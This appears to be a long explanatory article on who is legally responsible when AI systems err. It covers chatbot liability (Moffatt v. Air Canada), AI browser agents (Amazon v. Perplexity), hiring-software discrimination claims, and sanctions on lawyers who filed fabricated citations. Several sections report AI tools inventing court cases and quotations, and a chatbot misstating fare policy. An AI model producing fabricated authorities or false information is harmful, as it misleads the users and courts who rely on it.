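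The way a system is described can also reduce the blame placed on its user. Adding to the scenario a developer that had skipped security tests, or ignored their results, lowered people's ratings of the user but barely changed their ratings of the AI. In another study, describing the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out, lowered the user's blame for an innocent request from 50 to 28. A vendor that describes its product as a team of agents might therefore make the user look less responsible than if it described the same product as a single system.

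However, the researchers did not randomly assign participants to the two descriptions in that comparison. Those who read about one AI and those who read about two parts came from different studies, with average ages of about 38 and 45. The comparison between humans and AIs in swapped roles has the same problem. The groups were also small, with about 50 to 80 people each, and everyone read about the same crime, breaking into a bank. People may be less willing to treat an ordinary slip, such as a copilot getting a date wrong, as the AI's choice.

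### Wording and earlier work

Grammar alone may shift some blame. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) used a story about "Dr. AI", a system that gave dangerous health advice. One version made the AI the actor in its sentences, and the other made it an instrument. Participants with less experience of AI held it more responsible when it was the actor, but more experienced participants did not.

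This is slightly at odds with the document-review experiment, where the managers who responded to the label were the ones whose companies had already adopted AI employees. Using AI a lot may teach people to ignore the label as a figure of speech, while working at a company with AI on the org chart may teach them that the company means it. Daily AI use by itself did not clearly change the label's effect in that experiment.

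Calling a system a tool doesn't free it from blame either. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) compared an AI-based car warning system with a mechanical one. Participants regarded both as tools, but they held only the AI version partly responsible alongside the driver. Similarly, managers who believed they had used an AI tool still gave it about 14 of their 100 points.

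None of these experiments compares the word "copilot" with another name for the same office software, so they provide only indirect evidence about copilot framing. Studies of driver-assistance names come closer to testing the effect of a brand name.

### From stories to courts and offices

Carro and Lagnado study ordinary intuitions partly because legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. That is a good reason to take their results seriously, especially for juries. But their participants rated blame from 0 to 100 after reading a paragraph describing who gave the order and what the AI did, facts that are often disputed at trial. A judge has to apply a legal test to disputed evidence and give reasons that an appeal court can examine. Mock-juror studies of doctors who use AI are somewhat closer to a real trial, because participants decide whether a defendant should be liable.

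Office conditions are also hard to reproduce in an experiment. A participant risks nothing by accepting 56 points of responsibility for an imaginary bank's mistake, while a loan officer who might be fired for a real one has good reason to blame the software. The document-review experiment avoids part of this problem because working managers actually had to look for errors, but they had 20 minutes, an imaginary colleague and no career at stake. A company that uses one agent across many teams could run a better test by calling it a tool in half of them and an employee in the rest, then counting the errors that reach customers.

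## How courts decide whether the user, the vendor or the deployer acted

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow applications after the trip, so the airline turned him down. According to Business Law Today, the airline later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the chatbot had also linked to the page with the real policy.

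Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, and in February 2024 he won about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. As Sookman (2024) recounts in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal said this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". This was the tribunal's reading of an argument that Air Canada never explained, though retellings often say the airline claimed outright that its chatbot was a legal person.

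The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website and held the airline responsible for everything on the site. It otherwise applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently gave him false information through the chatbot, and that he relied on the information and lost money as a result.

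Air Canada also said he could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site. The tribunal saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. This is nearly the opposite of the duty to check in Microsoft's consumer terms. But the tribunal never had to decide whether a disclaimer would have protected the airline, because Air Canada referred to its contract terms without filing a copy.

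The ruling has become famous even though the airline barely contested the case. An employee represented the airline, and apparently nobody offered evidence about what kind of chatbot it was or who had designed it, according to Lenczner Slaght (2024), a Canadian law firm. The case supports the fairly modest rule that a deployer is responsible to its own customers for what its chatbot tells them. It doesn't address whether the deployer can then recover the money from the vendor, and it doesn't bind other courts.

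### How Perplexity's assistant shops on Amazon

Air Canada owned the website, ran the chatbot and sold the ticket. When a person sends an AI agent to someone else's website, those roles belong to different parties, and a court must decide which of them did what the website's owner is complaining about.

The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer. Comet has an optional AI agent, which the courts call the Assistant. If a user asks the Assistant to find a phone charger on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers analyse them and send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser follows those instructions, and Amazon's servers send it the next page. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains.

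Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal act applies to "whoever" intentionally "accesses" a protected computer without authorization. On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case went on. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court thought Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorized Perplexity's access, whether or not the customers had.

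### "A tool, not a person"

The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted that order on 4 August 2026. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the anti-hacking law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

The court began with the word "whoever", which means a person or an organization. The Assistant, "however advanced", was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it could not be the one that accessed Amazon. This ruled out the software but did not endorse copilot framing, because the court still had to decide whether the user or Perplexity was using the tool.

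The court decided who had accessed Amazon's computers by looking at which computer exchanged data with them. Following the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, it reasoned that access means entering a computer system. The user's browser sent the requests to Amazon and received the replies, so the court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help and that Perplexity had not.

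Perplexity compared the Assistant to ordinary browser features that act for a user, such as address autofill. Amazon answered, in substance, that autofill doesn't take directions from its maker's servers about where to go next. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) describes this as the novel issue in the case. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested an analogy that would have helped Amazon, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia.

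Two earlier cases treated access differently. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for causing messages to go out on Facebook with users' permission but without Facebook's. The court mostly discussed authorization and assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's servers. In a case against a firm called BrandTotal, a browser extension passively collected data that Meta's servers had already sent to the user's computer, and the court found no access. The Assistant does much more than BrandTotal's extension, but neither company's own servers contacted the website directly, and the Ninth Circuit treated this as decisive.

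The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's reading could "expose users themselves to criminal liability" for using an AI browser. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the result on the same ground it had argued in a brief to the court, that users operate the tool and Perplexity does not.

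The result is still odd, because it depends on where the browser runs. The user typed one sentence about a charger, and Perplexity's servers chose the individual clicks. If Perplexity moved the browser from the user's laptop to its own data centre, the user's request and the software's clicks would stay the same, but Perplexity's computers would now be connecting to Amazon's, and Perplexity might well lose. The test is easy to apply and suits a law about breaking into computers, but it is a poor guide to who should answer for a bad purchase.

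The judges seem to have been aware of this. They wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and had not decided whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions under other laws, including tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. They also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent would count as accessing a site. Because the appeal concerned a temporary order, the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims on the evidence so far.

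### Where the ruling leaves users

If the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon, the user may also be the one who broke Amazon's rules. The court said in a footnote that Amazon could still control access through its "private terms of service for its users". Those terms cover AI agents, but IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that they address customers who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent". Perplexity isn't obviously bound by them.

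McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, is pleased that the court replaced what he considers a bad precedent. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published the piece, is more uneasy in his added comments. He asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users, and he worries that people could face serious liability because they didn't check whether each site allowed their software. But he also understands why a website that has clearly refused AI agents would expect the law to support it.

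Goldman mentions two older cases that make the computer's location look less decisive. In the *Cablevision* case, a cable company ran a remote video recorder for its subscribers. The court held that subscribers made the copies because they pressed the button, even though the recordings were stored on the company's equipment. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to grab seats, and Ticketmaster won against it on several legal theories. As Goldman understands the murky facts, RMG also relayed its customers' requests through many internet addresses to avoid being blocked. A software company that keeps helping its customers get past a website's defences may eventually look like the one acting, even if a customer started the process.

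Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' power to set terms for agents that expose them to "rogue actions and unintended consequences" (MLex, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers do. The appeal depended heavily on what those servers do, so Perplexity could lose much of what it won in August if Amazon proves that the court was misinformed.

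That same weekend, Amazon also began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a popup saying that an unauthorized AI agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon's dispute was with Meta, which had refused to remove Amazon from Muse, but the popup relied on the customers' agreement with Amazon. Amazon also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says that the details go into secure storage and that Muse can use them without seeing them. This disagreement is close to Tung's analogy about the key, and a court deciding it might give considerable weight to who held the login details.

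### Mobley v. Workday

Perplexity benefited from the idea that the user was in charge. Workday, which sells HR and hiring software, has had less success with a similar argument.

Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools unlawfully discriminated against him by race, age and disability when they rejected his applications for more than 100 jobs. According to his complaint, one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers. Workday replied that it was only a software vendor and that its customers made the hiring decisions.

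Federal discrimination laws mostly bind employers, but three of them define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Mobley's claim depends on those definitions, which Chang (2026) discusses in *Algorithm as Agent*. In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, so the alleged agent here is Workday, not its software.

On 12 July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California allowed this claim to continue. She found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. Her reasoning relied heavily on how much of the decision Workday's AI made, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*. The claim would have been harder to make against software that simply applied an employer's own criteria, such as a filter that removes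 applicants without a nursing licence. Lin rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, as the law firm Seyfarth notes, and dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination.

She also gave an example of what could go wrong if vendors were never agents. A vendor could deliberately build a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges without telling the employers that used it. Nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, because the employers would have had no discriminatory intent and the vendor would not be an employer. This is a strong argument for being able to hold vendors liable, but it works best for deliberate misconduct, and most complaints about hiring software concern patterns that nobody intended.

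In the 2024 order, Lin ruled on a motion to dismiss, a stage at which the judge assumes that the complaint is true and asks whether it would amount to a legal claim. She did not find that the tools discriminated or that they worked as Mobley described. If the evidence shows that recruiters actually read the applications and made their own decisions, Workday's argument will look much stronger.

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which lets other applicants aged 40 and over join. An order of 6 March 2026 attracted plenty of commentary, but Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, based on the order itself, sums it up as "not much, carry on." The plaintiffs filed a third amended complaint later that month.

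On 22 June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss claims under California's employment discrimination law because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs, develops and operates its screening tools from California, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. She granted other parts of Workday's motion. Whether a vendor is liable remains undecided, as Fellows (2026) stresses in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*.

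The two cases take different approaches but don't contradict each other, because they apply different laws. Under the hacking law, the question is who entered a computer, so the Ninth Circuit followed the network traffic. Under discrimination law, the question is whether a company did an employer's work for it, so Lin looked at who was sorting the applicants. Mobley's theory also allows claims against both the vendor and the deployer, so an employer that hands its screening to Workday can still be sued, as can Workday.

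### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has barred one possible defense to that sort of claim. Assembly Bill 316, passed in 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, so it can cover a vendor, a deployer or an individual user. Such a defendant may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

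Labour unions supported the bill, while the technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*. The law restricts defendants less than its first sentence might suggest. Amendments in September 2025 clarified what defendants could still argue, according to the floor analysis in the California Legislature's *AB 316*. Defendants keep every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Comparative fault divides damages by each party's percentage share of the blame, as a Florida jury did between Tesla and a driver in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

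Suppose a property manager in Sacramento uses an AI agent to sort repair requests. The agent closes a tenant's report of a gas smell as a duplicate, and an explosion injures her. She sues both the manager and the vendor. Under California's AB 316, neither can defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. But the manager can present evidence that the vendor knew about the fault and didn't disclose it, and the vendor can present evidence that the manager switched off the alerts for urgent requests. AB 316 doesn't create a new right to compensation, so the tenant still has to prove that at least one of them was careless or that the product was defective.

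Because the law refers to the fault of a "person or entity", it also seems to prevent a jury from assigning 30% of the blame to the software and leaving that share of the damages unpaid. In the experiments on blame, by contrast, people readily assigned some of the blame to the AI.

Foreseeability will be the hardest argument to police. California no longer accepts "the agent decided this by itself" as a defence, but it might still accept "nobody could have predicted that the agent would do this." When the agent chooses its own steps, the two arguments are nearly the same. Courts have a partial answer, because in negligence cases they usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it would happen. The vendor in Sacramento may never have imagined this particular mistake, but software that sorts gas reports will obviously hurt someone if it ignores a serious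 one.

AB 316 would have barred the argument that the tribunal understood Air Canada to be making. It would have had little effect on Perplexity's argument, even in a state tort case, because Perplexity blamed the user and the law still allows a defendant to blame another person. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which seems right, because companies that sell copilots usually say that the user is responsible rather than the software.

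### What English law does without an AI statute

England and Wales have no equivalent of AB 316, but the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has concluded that existing contract and tort law will cover most cases, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains. The taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes English law for technology, published this conclusion in its final legal statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026. The statement does not bind judges, but courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier ones on cryptoassets and digital securities, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* by Whittaker, who was in the expert group that advised on the new statement.

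The statement also addresses vicarious liability (Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* gives a summary). A company can't be vicariously liable for its AI, because software can't commit a legal wrong. It remains vicariously liable for its human staff. If an accountant carelessly copies an AI's wrong figure into a client's tax return, the firm is liable for the accountant's mistake.

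It therefore matters whether software replaces a person or assists one. When a human clerk makes a careless mistake, the injured customer has to prove only that the clerk was careless, and the employer pays even if it recruited and trained the clerk perfectly. When software makes the same mistake, the customer has to prove carelessness by the people who built, chose, tested or supervised it. That could be much harder, especially against a company that bought a well-regarded product and followed the instructions. The taskforce also discusses possible negligence in failing to use AI, as 5RB's *Liability for AI Harms Legal Statement published* notes, so a professional will not necessarily be safe by avoiding it.

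Non-delegable duties may fill part of the gap. A person who owes such a duty can hand over a task but not the responsibility for having it done with care. A hospital owes one to its patients and can't escape it by hiring a contractor. The final statement covers these duties in more detail than the draft did, and Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law part 2*, treat this as one of its main additions. Such a duty could help a claimant, because a hospital that used AI for part of a patient's care could not simply blame the vendor. However, the leading English case on these duties involved a negligent contractor, and software can't be negligent. A court could get around this by asking whether the care itself fell below the proper standard, whoever or whatever provided it.

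The taskforce also expanded its discussion of causation. A claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. This can be almost impossible when a vendor's model, a deployer's settings and a user's haste all played a part. In some cases English courts accept proof that the carelessness made a material (more than trivial) contribution to the harm. Judges have kept that exception fairly limited, and an injured person can't count on it just because an AI system is hard to understand.

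### Who answers for a chatbot's false statement in England

Most chatbot mistakes cost people money without injuring them, and English courts are cautious about negligence claims for purely financial loss. Someone who relied on a false statement usually has to show that the defendant took on responsibility to them for its accuracy. The tenant in Leeds who missed her deadline because of Copilot would struggle to show this against Microsoft, which told her in its terms to check Copilot's answers. She would have a better case against her letting agent if she had instead asked the chatbot on its website, because the agent would have put it there to answer tenants' questions about a subject the agent was supposed to know. Her claim against the company that built that chatbot would probably be weaker, since she may never have heard of the company.

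A false statement that persuades someone to sign a contract can lead to a different claim under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, which requires the business on the other side to prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. If an English passenger in Moffatt's position brought this claim, the airline would have to explain why it trusted its chatbot. An assurance that the chatbot was usually right might not be enough if the airline had never tested it on bereavement fares.

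Deceit is much harder to prove because it requires a person who knew that the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. A company that leaves a chatbot running after a hundred complaints about the same false answer would come close to meeting that test. In defamation, a claimant doesn't have to prove that the publisher was careless, so the dispute is likely to be about who published the chatbot's words. English law also lacks the "actual malice" rule that helped defeat Mark Walters's claim in Georgia.

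### The facts that change the answer

Suppose a restaurant owner asks an AI assistant to order 40 bags of flour from a wholesaler, and it orders 400. The bags arrive, the owner refuses to pay, and the wholesaler sues.

Whether the assistant ran on the owner's laptop or in the vendor's data centre would matter if the wholesaler had banned AI agents and complained about the access. It would matter much less in deciding who pays the bill, because the order came from the owner's account and the wholesaler had no reason to know that the instruction was for 40.

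The owner might then try to recover the cost from the vendor. How much of the job the owner had delegated is relevant to that claim. An assistant that adds a zero to a clear instruction has failed at a simple task. If the owner had told it to "keep us stocked", there was no correct number to copy, and the vendor's software was choosing the quantity, as a purchasing manager would. In the Workday case, such delegation exposed the vendor to a claim, but only because discrimination law covers an employer's agents. No similar statute covers flour orders, so the owner would need a contract that supports the claim or proof that the vendor was careless.

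Past mistakes could shift blame toward the vendor or the owner. If other restaurants had reported the extra zero to the vendor in March and it was still appearing in June, the vendor would struggle to argue that the error was unforeseeable. But if the assistant had doubled the owner's sugar order a week earlier and the owner had kept using it without checking its orders, a court could hold the owner responsible for much of the loss. A court couldn't learn either fact from the product's name, and the only record of the second might be in the owner's email.

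The wholesaler's position would be very different if the mistake had been its own. If the owner had typed the order into a chatbot on the wholesaler's site, and the chatbot had confirmed 40 bags before the warehouse sent 400, the wholesaler would have been dealing with its own customer through its own software, as Air Canada was. It would then probably have to collect the flour.

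## Lawyers disciplined for fabricated citations

A court hearing the flour dispute would have to work out who was responsible for the extra zero, but judges can mostly skip that step when a lawyer files a fabricated citation, a reference to a case or quotation that an AI system made up. The lawyer's signature on the document certifies that the lawyer has checked it. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit disciplined two immigration lawyers and wrote that lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a false brief, not when they draft it with AI. It generally doesn't matter whether a false case came from software or from the lawyer's "own natural intelligence".

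Lawyers also fit the role of pilot in command better than most people who use AI. They can lose their licences, they decide when a brief is ready to file, and they can look up a case in a few minutes. None of this was true of the tenant in Leeds when Copilot gave her the wrong deadline.

### What the signature certifies

Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11, anyone who signs a filing in a US federal trial court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on serious reasons for changing it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi said in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* that judges assess that inquiry as of the moment of signing. Honest belief in a fake case is no defence, because the lawyer can't have read the case and so plainly didn't make a reasonable inquiry.

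State ethics rules also require lawyers to be competent, which includes knowing what a tool tends to get wrong. The duty of candour forbids lawyers from making false statements to a court and requires them to correct any they have already made. Senior lawyers must also supervise juniors and staff properly. The American Bar Association applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, quotes the opinion's advice that firms need clear AI policies and that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task.

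Courts leave less room for judgment about citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court wrote that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer hasn't personally read and verified. The Ninth Circuit quoted this with approval.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions that at least one state has changed its court rules to require verification in filings that the cited authorities exist. The Fifth Circuit considered an AI certification rule but declined to adopt one. Clio, which sells software to law firms, argues against special rules in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* because lawyers have always had to supervise typists and junior associates. That seems right for citations, since a second certificate mostly repeats what lawyers already certify by signing.

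### Mata and Ayinde

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the case that made the problem famous, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin of the business school HEC Paris, Castel based the penalty partly on the lawyers' decision to "double down".

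England's leading case is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which the High Court decided in June 2025 together with a second case. In *Ayinde*, a barrister cited five nonexistent cases in a homeless man's housing claim. In the other case, a solicitor relied on his client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that others could face contempt proceedings. It also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps against fabricated citations, and said that courts would ask in future whether they had done so.

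### From a missing case to a bar referral

Fabricated citations usually come to light when a judge, a law clerk or the other side's lawyer can't find a cited case. An opponent who wants sanctions under Rule 11 must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the filing. A judge who acts without a request from the opponent doesn't have to wait, but must issue an order to show cause, which requires the lawyer to explain why the court should not impose a penalty.

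In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026), the Sixth Circuit describes asking two lawyers for copies of every case they had cited. It also asked who wrote the briefs, whether they had used generative AI, and how they had checked the citations.

After the lawyer responds in writing, and often after a hearing, the judge chooses a penalty. Rule 11 limits the penalty to what will deter the lawyer and others from repeating the conduct. Judges can also use their inherent authority, but usually must find bad faith first. Besides imposing fines, they can order a lawyer to pay the other side's costs or leave the case. A Massachusetts federal judge did both to a California lawyer who had cited fictitious cases in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

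A court can bar a lawyer from appearing before it, but the state controls the lawyer's licence. Judges therefore often send their orders to the state bar, which runs its own disciplinary process. Daily Journal describes a California lawyer who admitted filing a motion with nonexistent citations and agreed to a recommended 30-day suspension and ten hours of training. California's bar has charged two other lawyers.

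Most penalties are small. Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's data on 12 October 2026. Of these, 158 recorded a payment of more than $1, with a median of $3,000, and only 116 recorded a professional sanction.

### The lawyers who refused to answer

In *Whiting*, two lawyers represented a man who had sued the city of Athens, Tennessee, over an incident at a fireworks show. Their briefs in three appeals contained more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact. They answered none of the Sixth Circuit's questions, and told the court that its order was void because a clerk had signed it and that the order's real purpose was to harass them.

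On 13 March 2026 the court fined each lawyer $15,000. It also ordered them to pay the city's legal fees for all three appeals and double its other costs. Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* puts the total at over $100,000. The court never learned whether the lawyers had used AI, and the sanctions did not depend on it.

Judge John Bush attributed the size of the fines to the number of appeals and to the steady stream of similar cases, which he took as proof that smaller fines had failed. Both lawyers had also been in trouble before for lack of candour and were appealing earlier sanctions at the time. *Whiting* is therefore a poor guide to the fine a lawyer would receive for one careless brief followed by an apology.

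### The typographical errors in LNU v. Blanche

The Ninth Circuit's case began with an asylum appeal whose opening brief cited "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", neither of which exists. Unlicensed law graduates wrote the firm's legal arguments, and the managing attorney signed the brief although no licensed lawyer read the cases it cited.

When a colleague noticed the problem before the hearing, the managing attorney told the court that the citations were typographical errors for *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. But those cases had different volume and page numbers and did not support the points in the brief. At the hearing, the colleague denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded minutes later that it was possible. The firm had also cited the imaginary Eduardo case in another client's appeal.

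On 3 June 2026 the court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. They had to send the order to their clients, their opponents and the judges in all their pending cases. For two years, everyone at the firm must state under penalty of perjury whether they used AI in a filing and, if so, which tool.

The judges said that a prompt admission and apology might have led to a lighter penalty, and they attributed the severity of the discipline, including the suspensions, to the repeated lack of candour. The court had already granted the clients' appeal, so the fake citations did not cause them to lose it.

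### When both sides filed fake cases

*Withers v. City of Aberdeen* is a dispute between a Louisiana lawyer and a Mississippi city over unpaid legal fees. Judge Sharion Aycock found six nonexistent cases in the briefs, two cited by the lawyer's side and four by the city's. All four lawyers in the case learned about their fake citations from her order.

Each side had an out-of-state lead lawyer, who wrote the briefs, and a Mississippi lawyer, who co-signed as local counsel. Withers's lead lawyer had used a drafting program called First Drafts and said she hadn't known that AI could invent cases. Aycock did not believe her. The city's lead lawyer had used research software that she initially said wasn't built to cover Mississippi. Her firm, where she was a partner, required lawyers to verify the software's output.

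On 8 June 2026 Aycock fined the lead lawyers $2,500 and $3,500 and barred them from her court for two years. The local lawyers had to pay $1,000 each and leave the case. She referred all four for discipline. The court also cancelled the clients' March trial and gave them 60 days to find new lawyers.

The case is also evidence that deterrence can fail. Withers's lead lawyer apologized at a hearing in January, but in March she filed two documents with fake AI-generated authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy case. Another judge sanctioned her for those filings in April.

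### The Oregon winery case

The largest payment by US lawyers in Charlotin's data, as of October 2026, came from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in which Joanne Couvrette sued her two brothers for control of an Oregon winery. Three of her side's briefs, filed over five months, contained 15 fake cases and eight false quotations, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). Her side then deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they were supposed to support, which the court called a coverup.

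Judge Mark Clarke permanently dismissed Couvrette's claims in December 2025. According to ABA Journal, he said that if any case deserved that outcome for misuse of AI, "this is it". LexBlog reports that he also found "persuasive" evidence that Couvrette had written the briefs herself and that her San Diego lawyer had put his name on them.

The often-quoted figure of about $110,000 combines a $15,500 fine with $94,704.38 of the brothers' legal fees (Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction*). A second order, in March 2026, made the local lawyer pay 15% of the fees, just over $14,000, for failing to take a meaningful part in the case (Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees*). That left the San Diego lawyer to pay nearly $96,000. Most of the total is compensation for work the brothers' lawyers had to do, so it isn't really comparable with a fine.

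### How far responsibility spreads

In both *Withers* and *Couvrette*, local lawyers were penalized for briefs they hadn't written. One of the Mississippi lawyers didn't know that his side was filing the motions. He had the authority and the skill to check them and had let his colleague sign for him without asking, so his case only resembles a moral crumple zone. Courts require out-of-state lawyers to work with a local one partly so that someone familiar with the court will supervise them. Aycock still treated the local lawyers as careless rather than dishonest, and fined them less.

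Supervisors can't shift the blame to the people they supervise either. In *LNU*, the managing attorney received the same penalty as the colleague who had denied in court that AI was used, although the graduates wrote the brief and the firm had supposedly banned AI. The court did not discipline the graduates.

Rule 11 normally makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations, and Castel fined the firm in *Mata*. But in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the judge punished three lawyers defending Alabama's prison system and spared their large firm, which had warned its staff about AI and acted quickly once the problem emerged. A firm's policy can therefore protect the firm, but it can also count against a lawyer who ignored it. Aycock treated the fact that the city's lead lawyer had broken her own firm's policy as evidence of bad faith.

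Lawyers who miss an opponent's fake citations don't usually face sanctions, but their side may be denied legal fees. In *Noland*, the court fined the offending lawyer $10,000 but refused to award the other side any fees, partly because its lawyers hadn't noticed the fake citations. In *Whiting*, the city's lawyers had questioned the citations in a footnote, which prompted the court's inquiry, and the city recovered its fees. The US government's lawyers didn't mention the fake cases in their *LNU* brief, and the court only noted the omission.

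### Blaming the tool or the assistant

Lawyers who blame their software have had little success, even when it was designed for legal work. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal research service Westlaw. According to Vaquill, the Sixth Circuit warned that a new tool still carries a risk of errors when "trusted legal technology providers" back it.

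After nonexistent cases appeared in eight filings, a lawyer for the insurer State Farm said she had believed that her AI platform was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations, according to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*. Her mistake is easier to understand than blind trust in a chatbot, but Rule 11 still required her to read the cases.

Blaming another person has not protected lawyers from discipline either. The Oregon Court of Appeals fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief with at least 15 fabricated citations, which he attributed to a search engine his law clerk had used (Law&Crime). In 2023, a Colorado disciplinary judge suspended a lawyer who had falsely blamed an intern.

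Courts reward honesty about what happened. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said she would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had taken responsibility. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), former federal prosecutor Rudy Renfer was not candid about his AI-drafted brief, but the court limited its sanction to a public reprimand because he had already suffered professionally.

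*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd* who only partly corrected a brief, removing the quotation marks from invented quotations but leaving in the false statements of law. The Delaware Court of Chancery issued an opinion on Rule 11 sanctions in the case on 13 November 2026.

### When the judge's own office makes the mistake

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew orders that contained serious errors. In New Jersey, Julien Neals's opinion in a shareholder lawsuit included made-up quotations and misstated case outcomes. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate's order temporarily blocking a state law on diversity programmes named the wrong parties and misquoted the law. Wingate initially called the errors clerical.

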